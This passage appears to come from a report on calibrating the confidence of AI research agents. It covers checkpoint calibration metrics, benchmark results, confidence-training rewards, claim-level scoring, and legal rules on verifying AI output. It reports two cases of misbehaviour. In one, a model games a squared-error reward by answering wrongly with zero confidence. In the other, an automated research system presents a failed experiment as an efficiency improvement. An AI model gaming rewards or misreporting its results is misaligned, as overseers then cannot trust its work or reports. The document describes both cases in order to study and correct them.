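Lin and colleagues measured how early agents go wrong in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a task. They used a planning program to calculate the agent's distance from the goal after every step and identify the first step that took it further away. In runs with such an error, the first one came about 35% of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models' stated confidence in the action at that step was about 85%.

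In about six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error. But only 10% of the Qwen runs and 8% of the Llama runs with an error succeeded, compared with 51% and 32% of all runs. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agents used up their steps repairing the damage. Harder tasks probably also cause more errors, so the lost steps may not fully explain the difference. Still, a warning at step 50 would have been too late to help.

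The failed web searches described earlier followed a course similar to the household simulation's, though the tasks differ. Nearly half of all tool calls in those searches came after the decisive error.

### Accurate steps and a wrong total

Asking an agent how sure it is of each step and multiplying the answers is not a reliable way to get a running estimate of its confidence, even if its confidence in every step is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues show why with a simple counterexample.

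Suppose a single coin toss decides the results of both steps in an agent's run. Heads makes both steps succeed, and tails makes both fail. The agent states 50% confidence at each step, which is right. Multiplying the two confidences gives 25%, but the whole run succeeds 50% of the time. Now suppose heads makes the first step succeed and the second fail, and tails does the reverse. The agent's 50% is still right for each step and the product is still 25%, but the run never succeeds.

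For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance that both succeed is

$$\Pr(\text{both}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two results. In the example this equals $0.25 + 0.25\rho$, which is 0.5 when the steps always succeed or fail together ($\rho = 1$) and 0 when exactly one of them succeeds ($\rho = -1$). The confidence in each step carries no information about $\rho$.

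Steps tend to succeed or fail together. A research agent that has misread the question will probably choose both bad searches and bad sources. Multiplying the true success rates of the steps therefore underestimates the chance of a run without errors. For Qwen3.5-9B in ALFWorld, the product over 20 steps was 49%, while 62% of runs had 20 steps without an error. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%.

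Multiplying an agent's stated confidences often gives too high a figure, because small exaggerations compound. If an agent states 95% confidence at each of four steps but is right 80% of the time, the product is $0.95^4 \approx 81\%$, while the chance that all four steps are right, if they are independent, is only $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$. Lin and colleagues found errors of this size when models answered chains of four mathematics or trivia questions, with expected calibration error rising from 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers to 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition where the errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence affected the total about ten times as much as the correlation did.

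An agent can also recover from a failed search, so it is better to ask it directly for the probability that its final answer will be right, and to test that estimate at several points in the run.

### Scoring confidence at checkpoints

Lin and colleagues define calibration for a whole run, or trajectory, as follows. Let $\hat{R}_t$ be the agent's estimate after step $t$ that the run will succeed, and let $Y$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The agent is calibrated if, at every step $t$ taken separately and for every probability $r$ that it states,

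$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid \hat{R}_t = r) = r.$$

To measure this, they propose the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). The tester records the agent's estimate at a set of checkpoints, pairs each estimate with the final result of its run, and groups the pairs by similar confidence. The rest of the calculation follows ordinary ECE, except that it compares each group's average confidence with the share of its checkpoints from successful runs. Nobody has to judge individual steps, so any set of finished runs with known results will do.

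TC-ECE pools checkpoints from all stages of a run, so overconfidence at one stage can cancel out underconfidence at another. Suppose 100 runs reach an early checkpoint. Fifty then finish successfully, and the other 50 reach a late checkpoint, after which 20 succeed. If the agent states 60% confidence every time, its TC-ECE is zero, because 90 of the 150 checkpoints, or 60%, come from runs that succeed. But 70% of runs succeed from the early checkpoint and only 40% from the late one, so the agent was 10 points underconfident early and 20 points overconfident late, when a supervisor would be deciding whether to stop the run.

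At each stage, evaluators should report the signed gap, which is the average stated confidence minus the share of runs that succeed. A positive gap means overconfidence.

| Task and model | Runs that succeeded | TC-ECE | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 65.7% | 0.125 | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7% | 0.248 | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | 0.209 | −0.117 | +0.420 |
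| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7% | 0.650 | +0.301 | +0.832 |

In HotpotQA, an agent looks up articles to answer questions that need facts from more than one of them. The agents had at most six steps for each of 300 questions. In all four combinations of task and model, the agents were overconfident late in the run, and the gap between their confidence and accuracy was much larger than it had been early on. Gemini 3.1 Pro's late gap was measured at only 13 checkpoints, so its size is uncertain.

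Lin and colleagues tried the usual way to correct overconfidence, fitting a single correction to all of Qwen2.5-32B's checkpoints. This cut its TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late gap almost unchanged. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise the lower figure for an agent that is still badly overconfident in its longest runs.

A model's confidence in a step is also a poor guide to its confidence in the whole run. In ALFWorld, both models were underconfident about individual steps throughout the run, even late in it, when they were overconfident about the outcome. An office therefore has to test the specific confidence figure it plans to use, whether that is for a step or for the run.

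### A step counter as a competitor

Long runs fail more often. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 16 steps on the easiest type of task and succeeded 97% of the time, while on the hardest it averaged 46 steps and succeeded 13.5% of the time. A formula that uses only the number of steps taken so far can therefore forecast success reasonably well, and an agent that has read all the evidence should do better.

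A model's own confidence often predicted success less well than a step counter did. In ALFWorld, the step counter separated successful runs from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 0.533 for the model's confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.768 and 0.293. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so a supervisor would have done better to reverse Llama's confidence than to trust it. The step counter was also much better calibrated for both models.

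The results on HotpotQA were mixed. Qwen2.5-32B's confidence separated good runs from bad slightly better than the step counter (0.591 against 0.562) but was less well calibrated, and neither difference was large enough to rule out chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs were so short that counting steps did no better than chance at separating good runs from bad (AUROC 0.495). Its confidence ranked runs better but was far too high.

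The comparison is fair only if the formula uses information available during the run. When Lin and colleagues also gave it the total length of each run, which is known only after the run ends, its AUROC on HotpotQA rose from 0.562 to 0.645.

Labeled runs can correct the level of an agent's confidence more easily than they can improve its ability to tell good runs from bad. On HotpotQA, 25 labeled runs improved calibration in about three-quarters of trials, and 200 did so in almost all of them, but the AUROC, which measures that ability, barely moved. For Llama-3.1-8B in ALFWorld, the correction brought TC-ECE below 0.001 by making the model state nearly the same probability every time, much like the system in the introductory example that always stated 65%.

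### Calibration on search benchmarks

OpenAI admitted in February 2025 that its deep research agent was poorly calibrated, which fits what researchers found on search benchmarks that year. The best known, BrowseComp, has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that calibration errors on both BrowseComp and a Chinese version were higher for agents with search tools than for models without them.

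*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) made such comparisons easier by combining 830 of the questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. It tested each model with a basic search tool that matches words and a better one that matches meaning. Its calibration error is much like ECE.

| Model | Accuracy, basic search | Calibration error, basic search | Accuracy, better search | Calibration error, better search |
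|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 13.5% | 70.1% | 9.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 12.6% | 63.5% | 16.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 28.7% | 46.5% | 42.9% | 40.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 22.0% | 36.1% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 69.0% | 35.4% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 51.6% | 28.7% | 44.1% |

With the better search tool, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-4.1's calibration error was four times as large, a difference that a buyer comparing only accuracy would have missed.

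In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) prompted two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1, to end each answer on BrowseComp with a confidence from 0 to 100. Answers with a stated confidence of 90% to 94% were right at most 53% of the time. Accuracy still rose with confidence. Below 70%, almost every answer was wrong, and above 95%, accuracy was more than double the model's overall average.

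Although such figures are useless as probabilities, they help in deciding when to try again. Ou and colleagues used separate questions to set a confidence threshold, then restarted the agent whenever it fell short, up to ten attempts in all. If no attempt reached the threshold, they kept the answer with the highest confidence.

| Method | gpt-oss-120b accuracy | Average attempts | DeepSeek-V3.1 accuracy | Average attempts |
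|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% | 1 | 29.5% | 1 |
| Majority vote of ten attempts | 47.5% | 10 | 36.7% | 10 |
| Restart if confidence is low | 52.1% | 3.76 | 41.3% | 5.67 |
| Restart with a summary of the last attempt | 48.7% | 3.31 | 40.1% | 5.55 |
| Restart and forbid the earlier answers | 54.5% | 3.87 | 41.8% | 5.72 |

Restarting the agent when its confidence was low took roughly half the compute of a ten-attempt vote, or less. It was also more accurate, except with DeepSeek-V3.1 on the Chinese version, where the vote did slightly better. For both models and in both languages, accuracy was lower when the new attempt received a summary of the failed one than when it started clean. This agrees with the earlier evidence that an agent's own history can keep it on a failing approach.

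The method still left almost half of gpt-oss-120b's answers wrong. At least one of ten attempts found the right answer in 70.3% of cases, so using confidence often failed to identify it. Ou and colleagues also told the models to assume every question had an answer and never to say they couldn't find it, so the results don't show whether the agents could recognize a question they couldn't answer.

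All of these agents are at least a year old, but newer agents may not be better calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested in August 2026, was more accurate than the older and smaller Qwen2.5-32B on the same HotpotQA questions but had twice the calibration error.

### What searching and longer reasoning do to confidence

Xuan and colleagues suspected that the type of tool mattered. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, factual questions with a search tool and math problems with a tool that runs code. They then took the questions it got wrong both with and without the tool and compared its confidence in the two cases.

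| Questions | Confidence when wrong, no tool | With tool | With tool and training to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, web search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA, web search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024, code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500, code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues explain that faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, and the model treats having searched as a reason to believe its answer. This is plausible and would help explain why agents stay confident when they reach a dead end. But the comparison used only one small model and tested the two tools on different kinds of question.

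Search can also improve judgment when it finds the right page. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) gave models 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The scientists who wrote the reports had labeled their confidence in each statement as low, medium, high or very high. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct label 48.7% of the time without search and 89.3% with it. Part of this gain may come from simply looking up the labels, because the reports are online and the labels appear next to the statements.

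Longer reasoning did not help. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could use up to 384 tokens (words or word fragments) for reasoning, it overestimated the scientists' confidence by 21.3%, compared with 6% without reasoning. On a set of substances that experts had rated for cancer risk, the overestimate rose from 15.6% to 35.6%. Accuracy on the climate statements started at 41.7%, peaked at 45.0% with a little reasoning, fell to 35.7% with 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the maximum of 24,576. The task tests how well a model judges the experts' confidence, which is related to but different from its confidence in its own answers.

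On BrowseComp-Plus, the effect of reasoning effort on calibration depended on the model. With the better search tool, gpt-oss-20b's calibration error fell from 36.3% at low effort to 27.8% at high effort. The larger gpt-oss-120b's accuracy rose from 24.9% to 42.9%, but its calibration error stayed at about 40% because its confidence rose too. With the basic search tool, its calibration error rose slightly.

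Better retrieval was the more reliable improvement, lowering the calibration error of eight of the ten models that Chen and colleagues tested with both search tools. When they gave GPT-4.1 all the relevant documents directly, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. So retrieval helps when it finds the decisive document, but otherwise it may make the agent more confident without good reason. An office should test calibration with the same search tool and reasoning setting it will use in practice.

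### Estimating confidence from the whole run

A developer can estimate confidence from the record of the run instead of trusting the agent's own figure. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, do this with a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration. It takes the probabilities the model gave to each token as it wrote and reduces them to 48 features. Some features describe how those probabilities change from step to step, and others describe how much they vary within a step. The rest describe the beginning and end of the run, or its overall shape, such as the number of steps.

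A simple formula then combines the features $x_1, \dots, x_{48}$ into a probability of success:

$$C = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{48}x_{48} + b)}}.$$

The weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ come from past runs with known results. One version sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

| Test | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, trajectory features | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, trajectory features |
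|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

Calibration error fell sharply on Humanity's Last Exam, but AUROC improved by only 0.03. The formula seems to capture mainly that the agent was usually wrong on that test. The gains on the other two tests are more useful because the new scores are also better at identifying bad runs.

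The method needs at most a few hundred labeled runs, and it was more stable than neural networks when Zhang and colleagues trained both on 100 to 400 runs. A version trained on several other tests also had the lowest calibration error on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants that was not in its training data.

The bigger obstacle is access to token probabilities, which most commercial providers don't release, as Matsnev (2026) points out in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*. The published tests also scored short answers at the end of a run, so they don't show whether the method works on long reports or whether it beats a step counter halfway through.

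Matsnev's alternative needs only a prompt. At each step, the agent states its confidence in its action and, separately, its doubt about whether the user's request is complete. If that doubt passes a threshold, the agent asks the user a question. In the café case, an agent that doesn't know which state the café is in should ask before it searches, because it can't find that out through research. On household tasks where half of the requests lacked necessary details, the F1 score, which here measures how well the agent asks at the right times, was 73% higher with this method than when the agent gave a single confidence figure. The method does not calibrate the agent's confidence in its final answer.

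### Training agents to state better confidence

A developer with access to the model can train it to report its confidence more accurately. Training usually rewards only correct answers, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded conclusion. Xuan and colleagues tested rewards that also depend on the stated confidence $q$.

One of them subtracts the squared error from the reward for a right answer. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

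$$y - (q - y)^2.$$

This reward has a loophole. A right answer with zero confidence scores $1 - 1 = 0$, and a wrong answer with zero confidence also scores 0, so a model can avoid any penalty by giving wrong answers with zero confidence. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-3B's calibration error fell from 0.528 to 0.091 with this reward, but its accuracy also fell, from 43.1% to 22.3%. Xuan and colleagues regard this as gaming the reward.

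To close the loophole, they designed a reward that pays more for any right answer than for any wrong one:

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\bigl(1 - (1-q)^2\bigr) & \text{if the answer is right,} \\ -\beta_2\,q^2 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

The positive constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much confidence affects the reward. A right answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. With this reward, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose slightly, to 45.5%, and its calibration error fell to 0.303. On factual questions from outside the training set, calibration error fell from 0.610 to 0.192 and AUROC rose from 0.702 to 0.763. Calibration also improved when the agents searched the live web instead of the fixed copy of Wikipedia used in training.

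A calibration error of 0.303 is still large. On AIME 2024, a set of hard mathematics problems, the same reward reduced the error only from 0.692 to 0.573. The method also needs many questions with known answers and a model whose weights the developer can change, so it is mostly an option for vendors. Xuan and colleagues tested models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on short answers, not long reports.

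### Confidence for each claim in a report

If a report with fifty claims has a single confidence score, the reader can't tell which claims to check. In *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026) built an agent that attaches confidence scores to individual claims. A planner divides the topic into sections, and a researcher module turns each section into specific questions. It thinks, searches and reads in a loop, giving a new confidence score after each action. A writer module then assembles the report.

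The score measures how well the evidence so far supports the current conclusion, which is not quite the probability that the conclusion is true. In the published example, the agent researches the principles of the investor Duan Yongping. Its confidence is 3 after the first search and rises to 8 after the agent opens one of the results. But the only text it reads there is a sentence that had already appeared in the search results. Opening the page seems to have raised the score even though the agent learned nothing from it.

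On a set of difficult search questions, the agent's calibration error was 0.34, barely better than the next best model's 0.36. Its reports scored 34.1 for quality, compared with 48.9 for Google's commercial agent. Yuan and colleagues observe that their agent gives higher confidence to claims based on figures or established science than to claims about policy or philosophy. This is sensible, but their published scores do not show whether the claims given higher confidence were more often true.

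*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, by Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), does compare claims with the truth, though for answers to short questions. Their software splits an answer into claims of at most 15 words and scores each one by combining two signals:

$$\text{confidence} = \alpha \times \text{frequency} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{verification}.$$

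Frequency is the share of repeated answers that contain the same claim. Verification is a model's assessment of whether the claim is correct. Questions with known answers determine the weight $\alpha$ and a further correction to the scores.

On trivia questions, this gave GPT-4o a calibration error of 0.006, compared with 0.096 for an ordinary correction applied to the whole answer. But the scores were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.623 against 0.765. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around false assumptions and common misconceptions, the claim-level error was 0.412, compared with 0.118 for the ordinary correction. GPT-4o stated falsehoods fluently and consistently, and the scores reflected that consistency. A method in which one model cross-examines another did better, with an error of 0.112.

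Research requests often contain false assumptions too. Abbasli and colleagues recommend adding an outside check, such as retrieval or cross-examination, when the question may be misleading. They did not test their method on research reports, where one bad source can support many claims.

### A test plan for a research agent

The plan below combines these methods. No one has tested it as a whole.

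A test of the agent's confidence should include questions with known answers from finished projects, some that the available sources can't answer, some with false assumptions, and some that omit a necessary detail, such as which state is involved. The agent should run with the same model version, search tools, reasoning setting and budget as in real work.

**Checkpoints.** Testers should choose the checkpoints before the test, for example after 5, 15 and 30 searches, just before the report, and before any action that is hard to reverse, such as sending an email. They shouldn't use fractions of the run's length, because nobody knows the length until the run ends. At each checkpoint, they should copy the conversation and ask the copy for the probability that the final answer will be right. Using a copy keeps the question from affecting the run. They should also turn off any rule that ends runs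 early, including the limit on useless results, because it would determine which runs reach the late checkpoints.

For each checkpoint, the tester records which run it belongs to, the number of searches so far, the stated probability and whether the run eventually gave a correct answer. A run that never answers counts as a failure, unless the question had no answer and the agent reported that. The tester also records whether the agent had found the key evidence, since that shows whether its searching or its reasoning needs improvement.

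Reviewers should check a few randomly chosen claims at each confidence level in each report, plus every claim on which the conclusion depends. Sampling more reports is better than sampling more claims per report, because claims in the same report often share sources and mistakes. Reviewers should see each claim and its source but not the agent's confidence, and should record separately whether the source supports the claim and whether other evidence contradicts it. When estimating the error rate for whole reports, they should weight each confidence level by the number of claims it contains.

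Suppose 200 test runs give these results:

| Searches so far | Runs still going | Average confidence | Runs that succeeded | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 62% | 130 (65%) | −3 points |
| 15 | 120 | 66% | 66 (55%) | +11 points |
| 30 | 60 | 75% | 24 (40%) | +35 points |

Average confidence across all 380 checkpoints is only about 7 points too high, but the error is much larger late in the run. After 30 searches, the agent is more confident than at any earlier point, while its chance of success has fallen to 40%. With 60 runs, the true rate after 30 searches could be anywhere from about 29% to 53%, so the agent is overconfident by at least 22 points. To calculate such a range for several checkpoints together, the tester has to resample whole runs, because checkpoints from one run share the same result.

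The office should decide in advance which results will block use:

- If the agent is clearly overconfident at a late checkpoint by more than the office can tolerate, it should not run past that point without supervision. In the example, someone should review every run that reaches 30 searches, whatever confidence the agent states.
- If a step counter separates good runs from bad as well as the agent's confidence does, the office should use the step counter to decide when to intervene.
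- If answers or claims above the acceptance threshold are wrong more often than the cost formula allows, nobody should accept them unreviewed. The same applies if there are too few of them to tell. Even for a 5% error rate, the office needs 59 correct answers in a row from separate runs.

A good average over the whole test should not override any of these results.

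## Reporting uncertainty and deciding what a person must check

A well-calibrated tool can still mislead its users, because calibration describes accuracy across many answers and a client usually acts on just one. The risk depends largely on how the report presents uncertainty and whether anyone checks its claims.

### What a calibrated number leaves out

Suppose the café memo gives the renewal a 60% chance in court. The tool may have read all the relevant decisions and found the law closely balanced, or it may have read nothing from the state supreme court and lowered its confidence to allow for that. The 60% could be well calibrated in either case, but the lawyer should respond differently. If the search was incomplete, she should finish it. If the law is close, more research won't help, and she should tell the owner to send the certified letter.

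Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from the question itself and epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out that the standard calibration measures treat the two alike, although better retrieval can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. A tool could therefore pass a calibration test without indicating to users which kind of uncertainty they face.

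A percentage given without reasons also makes it hard for readers to factor in what they already know. If the lawyer remembers that the landlord once accepted a renewal by email, she should raise the 60%, unless the tool has already counted that fact. She can't tell whether it has without seeing the reasons for the figure.

### How readers respond to confident and hesitant wording

Readers judge an answer partly by its tone. In a 2024 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers opened with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with the AI less often and were right more often. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

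Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people who read language models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made readers more confident, though the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the models' internal confidence brought readers' trust closer to the models' accuracy. The models in both studies are now old, but readers' habits have presumably changed less.

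These results are a reason for caution about the long answers that models gave on Legal Research Bench. They also suggest that a report's wording should reflect how certain each claim is. Hedging every sentence is no more useful than hedging none, because neither helps the reader find the doubtful claims.

### Research that confirms a wrong answer

A cautious reader might look for independent evidence before relying on an answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They had 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answer 48 questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language.

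Participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and revised their probabilities. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI, they gave their final probabilities. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right. They chose the right answer about 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so they would have done at least as well by accepting all its answers.

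Participants often treated a lack of contradiction as confirmation. One who had accepted a wrong answer wrote, "There [was] no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI." How much that should count depends on how likely the research was to expose a mistake. Call that chance $s$, and suppose that research never casts doubt on a right answer. If the answer starts with a 75% chance of being right and the research finds nothing against it, the chance becomes

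$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25(1-s)}.$$

If the research would expose 90% of wrong answers, an answer that survives it has a 97% chance of being correct. If it would expose only 10%, the chance is 77%, and the 20 minutes of research have barely raised it. Participants without legal or medical training probably exposed a share closer to 10%. GPT-4's research questions gave them little help. Experts thought that only 39% of those written for its wrong answers were likely to lead a layperson toward the right one.

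Showing people arguments for both answers may help more. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, participants who talked to a language model before answering were right 69% of the time. Those who also read the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, still no better than the model alone. The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), adds that the arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. Including the best opposing argument in a report therefore seems to protect readers when the model is wrong, even if it doesn't improve their decisions overall.

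A lawyer who knows where to look would probably do better than these participants, and the effect may differ with newer models. But many people who use AI for legal questions have no lawyer and are in much the same position as the freelancers. Even an expert should start searching before reading the tool's conclusion, because writing down a probability beforehand, as the participants did, evidently wasn't enough.

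### What a usable report contains

A report on a legal or research question should include:

- A confidence figure for each claim that the conclusion depends on, and one for the conclusion itself.
- The strongest opposing argument, with the best authority or data for it.
- The databases and queries the tool used, including searches that found nothing, and any sources it could not reach.
- The lines of research it abandoned, and why.
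- The fact, authority or experiment that would change the conclusion.

The café memo's original conclusion might have read:

> The tenant has validly renewed the lease. State law treats an email as a writing, and appellate courts have upheld emailed notice. The landlord has no sound basis for refusing the renewal.

Before the tool has found the supreme court's decision, a better version would be:

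> There is about a 55% chance that a court would uphold the renewal. The email very probably counts as a writing under a state statute (95%). It is much less clear whether email can replace the certified mail that the lease requires. Two appellate decisions accepted emailed notice, but under supply contracts, not leases. The landlord's strongest argument is that the lease names one method of delivery and the tenant used another. Searches for decisions on certified mail and lease renewal found none from the appellate courts and did not cover the state supreme court, where a decision could settle the question either way. The tool dropped an argument that the landlord had waived the requirement, because the file shows no earlier notices by email. The tenant can remove the doubt by sending a certified letter before March 31.

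The percentages are invented, but the rest shows the lawyer where the advice is weak and points her to the supreme court's decisions. It also gives the owner a cheap way to avoid the problem, even if the lawyer never checks those decisions.

Research findings need the same treatment. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, describe a paper written by The AI Scientist, an automated research system. Its task was to reduce the computing needed to train neural networks without losing accuracy. The new training schedule raised accuracy but also raised the computing cost. The paper nevertheless presented the result as:

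> The new schedule improves training efficiency.

An honest version, with some invented details, might read:

> The new schedule did not meet the goal of reducing computing at the same accuracy (97%). Accuracy rose, but so did the amount of computing. The schedule may be better in itself, or the model may have benefited from more computing, and the experiments do not favor either explanation (50% each). Two variants that used less computing crashed, and the agent abandoned them. Running the old schedule with as much computing as the new one would show which explanation is right.

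A tool that reports its own weaknesses can still be wrong about them. The opposing argument it lists as strongest is only the strongest one it found. Its account of the search should come from the software's log instead of the model's memory.

### What professional rules require

Lawyers remain responsible for what they file, however confident a tool's answers sound. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, advises that how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize many contracts need not reread them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. This example comes closest to recommending the kind of testing that calibration requires, but the opinion does not specify how accurate a tool has to be.

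Court rules on citations are stricter.

| Where | What a person must verify | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Cited authorities exist and are accurate, with none misstated or out of context | Proposed, with comments open until January 12, 2027 |
| Texas | The filing is accurate, and its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Proposed in June 2026, with no final approval in the court's orders through September 22 |
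| Florida | Cited authorities exist, and the citations are accurate | Adopted in May 2026 |
| US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit | All cited authorities and quotations | Adopted in November 2026, with penalties from the start of 2027 |
| England and Wales | AI research, against authoritative sources | High Court ruling, June 2025 |

California's proposed rule on lawyers' use of AI has become narrower. The first draft would have required lawyers to review and verify any AI output they used in representing a client, according to LawNext's *California bar proposes rule requiring lawyers to verify every AI output* (2026). After public comments, the drafting committee changed this to a duty to exercise professional judgment about the technology's inputs and outputs. Lawyers would still have to verify authorities they cite to a court, a client or another party, including those in an office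 memo that goes to the client (State Bar of California, *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The amendments are open for another round of comments (State Bar of California, *Public Comment*). Indisputably's *California's Proposed Ethics Rules Emphasize Duty to Avoid AI Hallucinations* argues that they only spell out duties lawyers already have.

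Under the Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), anyone who signs a court filing would represent that they have verified its accuracy, whether or not they used AI. They would also represent that the filing is not groundless, but only to the best of their knowledge after reasonable inquiry. The representation about accuracy has no such qualification, so a tool's 99% confidence would be a weak defense for citing a fabricated case. An official comment adds that the rule is not meant to cover disputes about how to interpret or apply real authorities. The court expected the rule to take effect on October 1, but Demir still described it as a proposal later that month.

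Florida has already changed its rules (UNC Law Library). In November, the Tenth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from six western states, announced a rule requiring lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). Connecticut's state judges also require filers to verify any evidence that generative AI produces (Law360, *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*).

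In England and Wales, the High Court ruled in *Ayinde* that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on research that someone else did with AI.

None of these rules sets a numerical standard for calibration or accuracy. An order from the Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel, *In re: Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Submissions* (2025), states that AI platforms lack the "necessary guarantees of accuracy and reliability" for legal writing, but it gives no figure either. A court that wanted to set a numerical standard would have little data to base it on, because developers rarely publish calibration results for their models.

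The court rules also mainly cover authorities cited in a filing, so a lawyer could truthfully sign the certificate for a brief that omits the supreme court's decision. The general duty of competence requires a proper search, but lawyers don't have to certify that they made one.

### Whether human review is worth the time

Part of the argument for human review is that courts will not accept a confidence score, a second model or a vendor's guarantee in its place. Demir found that checking one model against another halved wrong citations, but still concludes that lawyers must read every authority they cite. A lawyer may also have information about the client that no tool has, and a court can discipline a lawyer.

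The argument against relying on it is practical. Suppose a tool drafts in minutes a memo that would take a lawyer five hours. If the memo cites ten decisions and each takes 20 minutes to read, the lawyer spends over three hours reading them. A new search for missing authority could easily use up the rest of the time saved. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* reported that an Illinois federal magistrate judge withdrew a standing order on generative AI almost a year after issuing it, finding it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome.

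Review can also become a formality if a tired lawyer signs a certificate without reading anything. Even an honest reviewer may add little. Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone, with the losses mainly in decision tasks. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone.

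This suggests using people where they have an advantage. A lawyer with the opinion open can usually tell whether it supports a sentence, and courts require that check anyway. To find missing authority, the reviewer should search independently, starting from the question instead of the draft.

An office can test whether its reviewers are checking carefully by planting a few errors in practice memos, such as a misdescribed holding or a missing exception, and counting how many they catch. Reviewers should also record the passage in each authority that supports the memo's claim, which takes little extra time if they have read the authority.

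### Making claims easier to trace

Reviewers spend much of their time finding the right passage. Rasheed and colleagues argue that as AI makes reports easier to produce, a careful reader's effort goes mainly into working out which evidence supports which sentence. They report that citation accuracy ranges from 40% to 80% across deep research systems, so a reader cannot assume that a citation supports the claim beside it.

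Part of the cause is that many of these systems retrieve documents by similarity of meaning. A claim that a treatment reduces a symptom is similar to any paper that discusses both, so the search may return a study that found no effect as readily as one that found a large effect. Likewise, a search for legal decisions on emailed notice can return one that rejected such notice.

An ordinary activity log doesn't solve the problem. It records the queries an agent ran and the pages it opened, but not which passage led to which conclusion. Rasheed and colleagues propose storing a link between each important claim and its evidence, labeled to show whether the evidence supports or contradicts the claim. They would judge a system on four measures:

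| Measure | Question for the café memo |
|---|---|
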